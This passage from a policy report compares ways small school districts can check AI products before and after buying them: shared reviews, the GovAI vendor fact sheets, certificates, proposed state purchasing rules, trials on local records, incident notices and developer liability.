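The method also works on vendors smaller than the American giants. In July 2026 AFAS, a supplier of personnel and payroll software, changed its product after SURF found 14 high privacy risks, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF*. This is encouraging for districts, whose vendors are usually much smaller than Google.

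### A shared questionnaire in the United States

US local governments have organised themselves more loosely. Staff in San José, California, found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data, and heard the same complaint from other agencies. In November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By August 2025 the coalition had over 850 public agencies as members.

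The coalition's main tool is a fact sheet with 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and bias. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the fact sheet and the coalition's standard contract clauses as two documents critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a registry, so a district can look up a product without needing a reply from the vendor.

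The answers often give too little information to be useful. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. They scored the sheets from 1 to 3 on several topics. Sixteen sheets received the top score for intended use and its limits, but 22 received the lowest for training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, including 18 that named a performance measure but gave no figure for it. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, which would have let buyers compare products.

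Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for not disclosing more. Some saw the public registry mainly as a place to advertise. Others feared that competitors would read their answers, or obtain them through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. The coalition's review checks mainly whether a sheet is complete, so each agency has to judge the answers itself.

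The coalition's members therefore use the same questions, but each reads the answers on its own. The coalition has no equivalent of Privacy Company to test the answers, and no regulator threatened to stop its members from using a product. Kuehnert and colleagues still see the sheet as a useful way to start a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an agency could follow up by asking who reviews what. The researchers recommend combining the sheets with independent audits and pilots, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone.

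### Certificates and who pays for them

Because agencies learn so little from the sheets, they often rely on certificates instead. The most common is SOC 2, an independent accountant's report on a company's controls for matters such as security and confidentiality. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A vendor could meet both and still sell a predictor with the newcomer flaw, because neither measures how often a particular product is wrong about a school's pupils.

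Schemes specific to education are more relevant to classrooms, but they also depend heavily on companies' own documents. Digital Promise, a US non-profit, certifies AI products as responsibly designed after reviewing evidence that the developers submit. Common Sense, another non-profit, rates products' privacy by reading their published policies. A trained evaluator reads and interprets these documents for thousands of schools, but can't discover that a document is wrong without testing the product.

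Companies hire and pay the examiners who assess them for SOC 2 and ISO certificates. An examiner that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. In the Dutch system, the buyers' cooperatives commission the review, so the reviewer has less to gain from a favourable result. But buyers must then fund the review, and each may wait for the others to pay. SIVON avoids much of this problem because it receives public funding.

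### Two proposals for US states

A state could pay for such reviews and require districts to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes conditions for buying high-risk AI, including tools whose predictions of pupils' performance have serious consequences. Before signing a contract, a district would complete a checklist covering error rates, results by group, known limitations and appeals. The checklist would also record who tested the product and whether the tester had a financial interest in its sale. The district would then publish an impact assessment, report annually on errors and disparities, and stop using the tool after three years unless it renewed the authorisation.

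This is a lot of work for a district with one IT coordinator. The Federation recognises that many districts lack the capacity, and proposes state training, templates and an optional list of approved vendors. A district that chose from the list could avoid doing its own full review. The list would help small districts more than the checklist would, but only if the state tested products instead of just collecting the vendors' paperwork. The Federation also wants states to require independent evaluation of high-risk systems, possibly by public universities.

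ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a model law from an education policy organisation, would give vendors more of the work. They would have to complete the impact assessment and update it every year, monitor accuracy and bias, and hold SOC 2 certification or equivalent. The state would publish a list of the tools it had reviewed, and districts would mainly have to notify families.

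However, ExcelinEd's proposal covers only generative AI that teaches pupils directly, so it would not apply to the dropout tool. Its section on educational efficacy is "intentionally left blank", and the minimum criteria for the state's review are privacy, security, transparency, fit with teaching and accessibility, so a product could appear on the list without evidence that it helps pupils learn. Neither proposal includes evidence from a state that has tried it.

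### Protection that works without a reader

Some rules protect pupils even if nobody at the school reads the documentation. The simplest is a ban, and the Federation would prohibit schools from using scores that predict misconduct as justification for suspending or expelling a pupil. A superintendent can follow that rule without knowing how the score works.

England has set standards for the product itself. In January 2025 its Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI in schools, and a year later it expanded them into product safety standards. These are mainly for developers and suppliers, and cover filtering of harmful content, alerts to staff, security, privacy and testing. The 2026 version added risks such as manipulation and harm to pupils' emotional development. A working filter protects pupils whether or not their teacher has read about it. But the standards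 are guidance, and a school that asks a supplier whether its product complies may receive another unverified claim. They also cover only generative AI, so they would not apply to the part of the dropout tool that calculates the scores.

A trial on the district's own cases would show how well the tool predicts outcomes for its pupils. The coordinator could take last year's records as they stood in February, have the tool score them, and compare the scores with what happened to the pupils afterwards. The cut-off date matters because later entries could make the tool look more accurate than it would have been in February. Researchers at the University of Michigan found weaknesses in Epic's sepsis model by testing it this way on their own hospital's records.

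The school has far fewer cases than the hospital, but it could still catch a large flaw. The hypothetical tool flags 242 of 2,000 pupils, or about 12%. At that rate it would flag three or four of the 30 newcomers, and would flag eight or more by chance only about 2% of the time. If it flagged 20, something would clearly be different about newcomers. They might really be more likely to drop out, so the coordinator would need to open a few of their records to check. There she would see absences dated before the pupils enrolled.

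Such a trial might require a few days of staff time and an agreement to protect the pupils' data. It could not show how many future dropouts the tool misses, and the district would have to repeat it after major updates. The district could also make the purchase conditional on the result, which would give it some bargaining power before signing.

Incident notices could help after the purchase. ExcelinEd's model law would require vendors to report material safety or privacy incidents to the state and the affected district within 72 hours of discovering them. The Federation would have districts notify families and the state, and suggests a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. In Wisconsin, such a duty might have required the state to tell schools about the racial gap in false alarms, if the law had counted that gap as an incident. But a notice helps only after someone has found the problem, and the vendor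 may not know which districts the problem affects.

### Duties on the developer

Lawmakers can also make the developer responsible for the product's safety before or after it reaches the school. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to check that the systems comply before selling them. Providers of high-risk education systems will do this check themselves, with no outside review required, so a vendor that never thought to test its product with newcomers could still pass.

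Liability applies after harm has happened, but a vendor that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find flaws that its customers would miss. Suppose the newcomer flaw causes $5,000 of harm a year in each of 200 districts, or $1 million in total, and would cost $60,000 to repair. Counting one year's harm, the repair saves the vendor money only if it expects to pay for more than 6% of that harm. Pupils who never learn that they had a risk score will not sue, so the share it actually pays could easily be lower.

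The law may not cover the harm either. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property or data. A pupil usually suffers none of these when a false score leads her teachers to expect less of her.

### Whether these measures could replace disclosure

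Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of mandated disclosure is an argument for replacing it with measures like these. If small districts seldom read or act on instructions, a vendor would do more good by testing its product than by documenting it.

That argument is persuasive for documents that only the school is meant to read, but most of the alternatives need documents too. The Dutch reviewers had to read Google's terms to discover the 17 purposes. The Flemish minister hoped to finish assessing Smartschool, a widely used school platform, by summer 2026, if the supplier delivered the necessary documentation on time. A court deciding whether a vendor knew about the newcomer flaw would want to see the vendor's test records. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order companies to disclose such evidence, and a product is presumed defective if the company fails to comply.

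Documents for these readers can be long, technical and confidential. Confidentiality could remove one of the reasons vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues for disclosing so little. The Federation proposes something similar, with a public assessment for parents and, where needed, a more detailed appendix for regulators.

### What each measure would cost a small district

The estimates of work and the judgements of evidence in this table are approximate.

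| Measure | Work for the district | Conditions it helps to meet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared review, as in the Netherlands | Changing settings and completing a local assessment | Accuracy, reading, understanding | Good evidence that suppliers changed products; little on harm to pupils |
| GovAI fact sheet | Reading the answers and asking more questions | Production, delivery | Weak; most sheets lack performance results |
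| Certificates | Checking what the certificate covers | Accuracy, mainly on security and privacy | Little on whether AI tools make fewer errors |
| State purchasing rules | Heavy under the Federation's plan unless the state helps; light under ExcelinEd's | Potentially all six | Untested proposals |
| England's standards | Asking the supplier for proof | Accuracy; some protection needs no reader | Little on results so far |
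| Trial on the district's own records | A few days, repeated after major updates | Accuracy for its own pupils, action | Good in hospitals, sparse in schools |
| Incident notices | Reading a short notice and responding | Delivery, reading | Untested for school AI |
| Developer testing and liability | Almost none | Production, accuracy | Depends on enforcement and on someone discovering the harm |

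Shared review has the best record among the measures that small districts could use, but so far it has succeeded on privacy, where the same contract terms and software settings apply to every customer. A trial takes more work from each district and is better suited to finding errors that depend on local records. A shared reviewer could greatly reduce that work by writing the test once, including the invented pupil who enrols in January, and sending every district the steps for running it. Districts could report their results back, much as SURF asks its members to report complaints, so that a district with 30 newcomers would contribute to a test on thousands.
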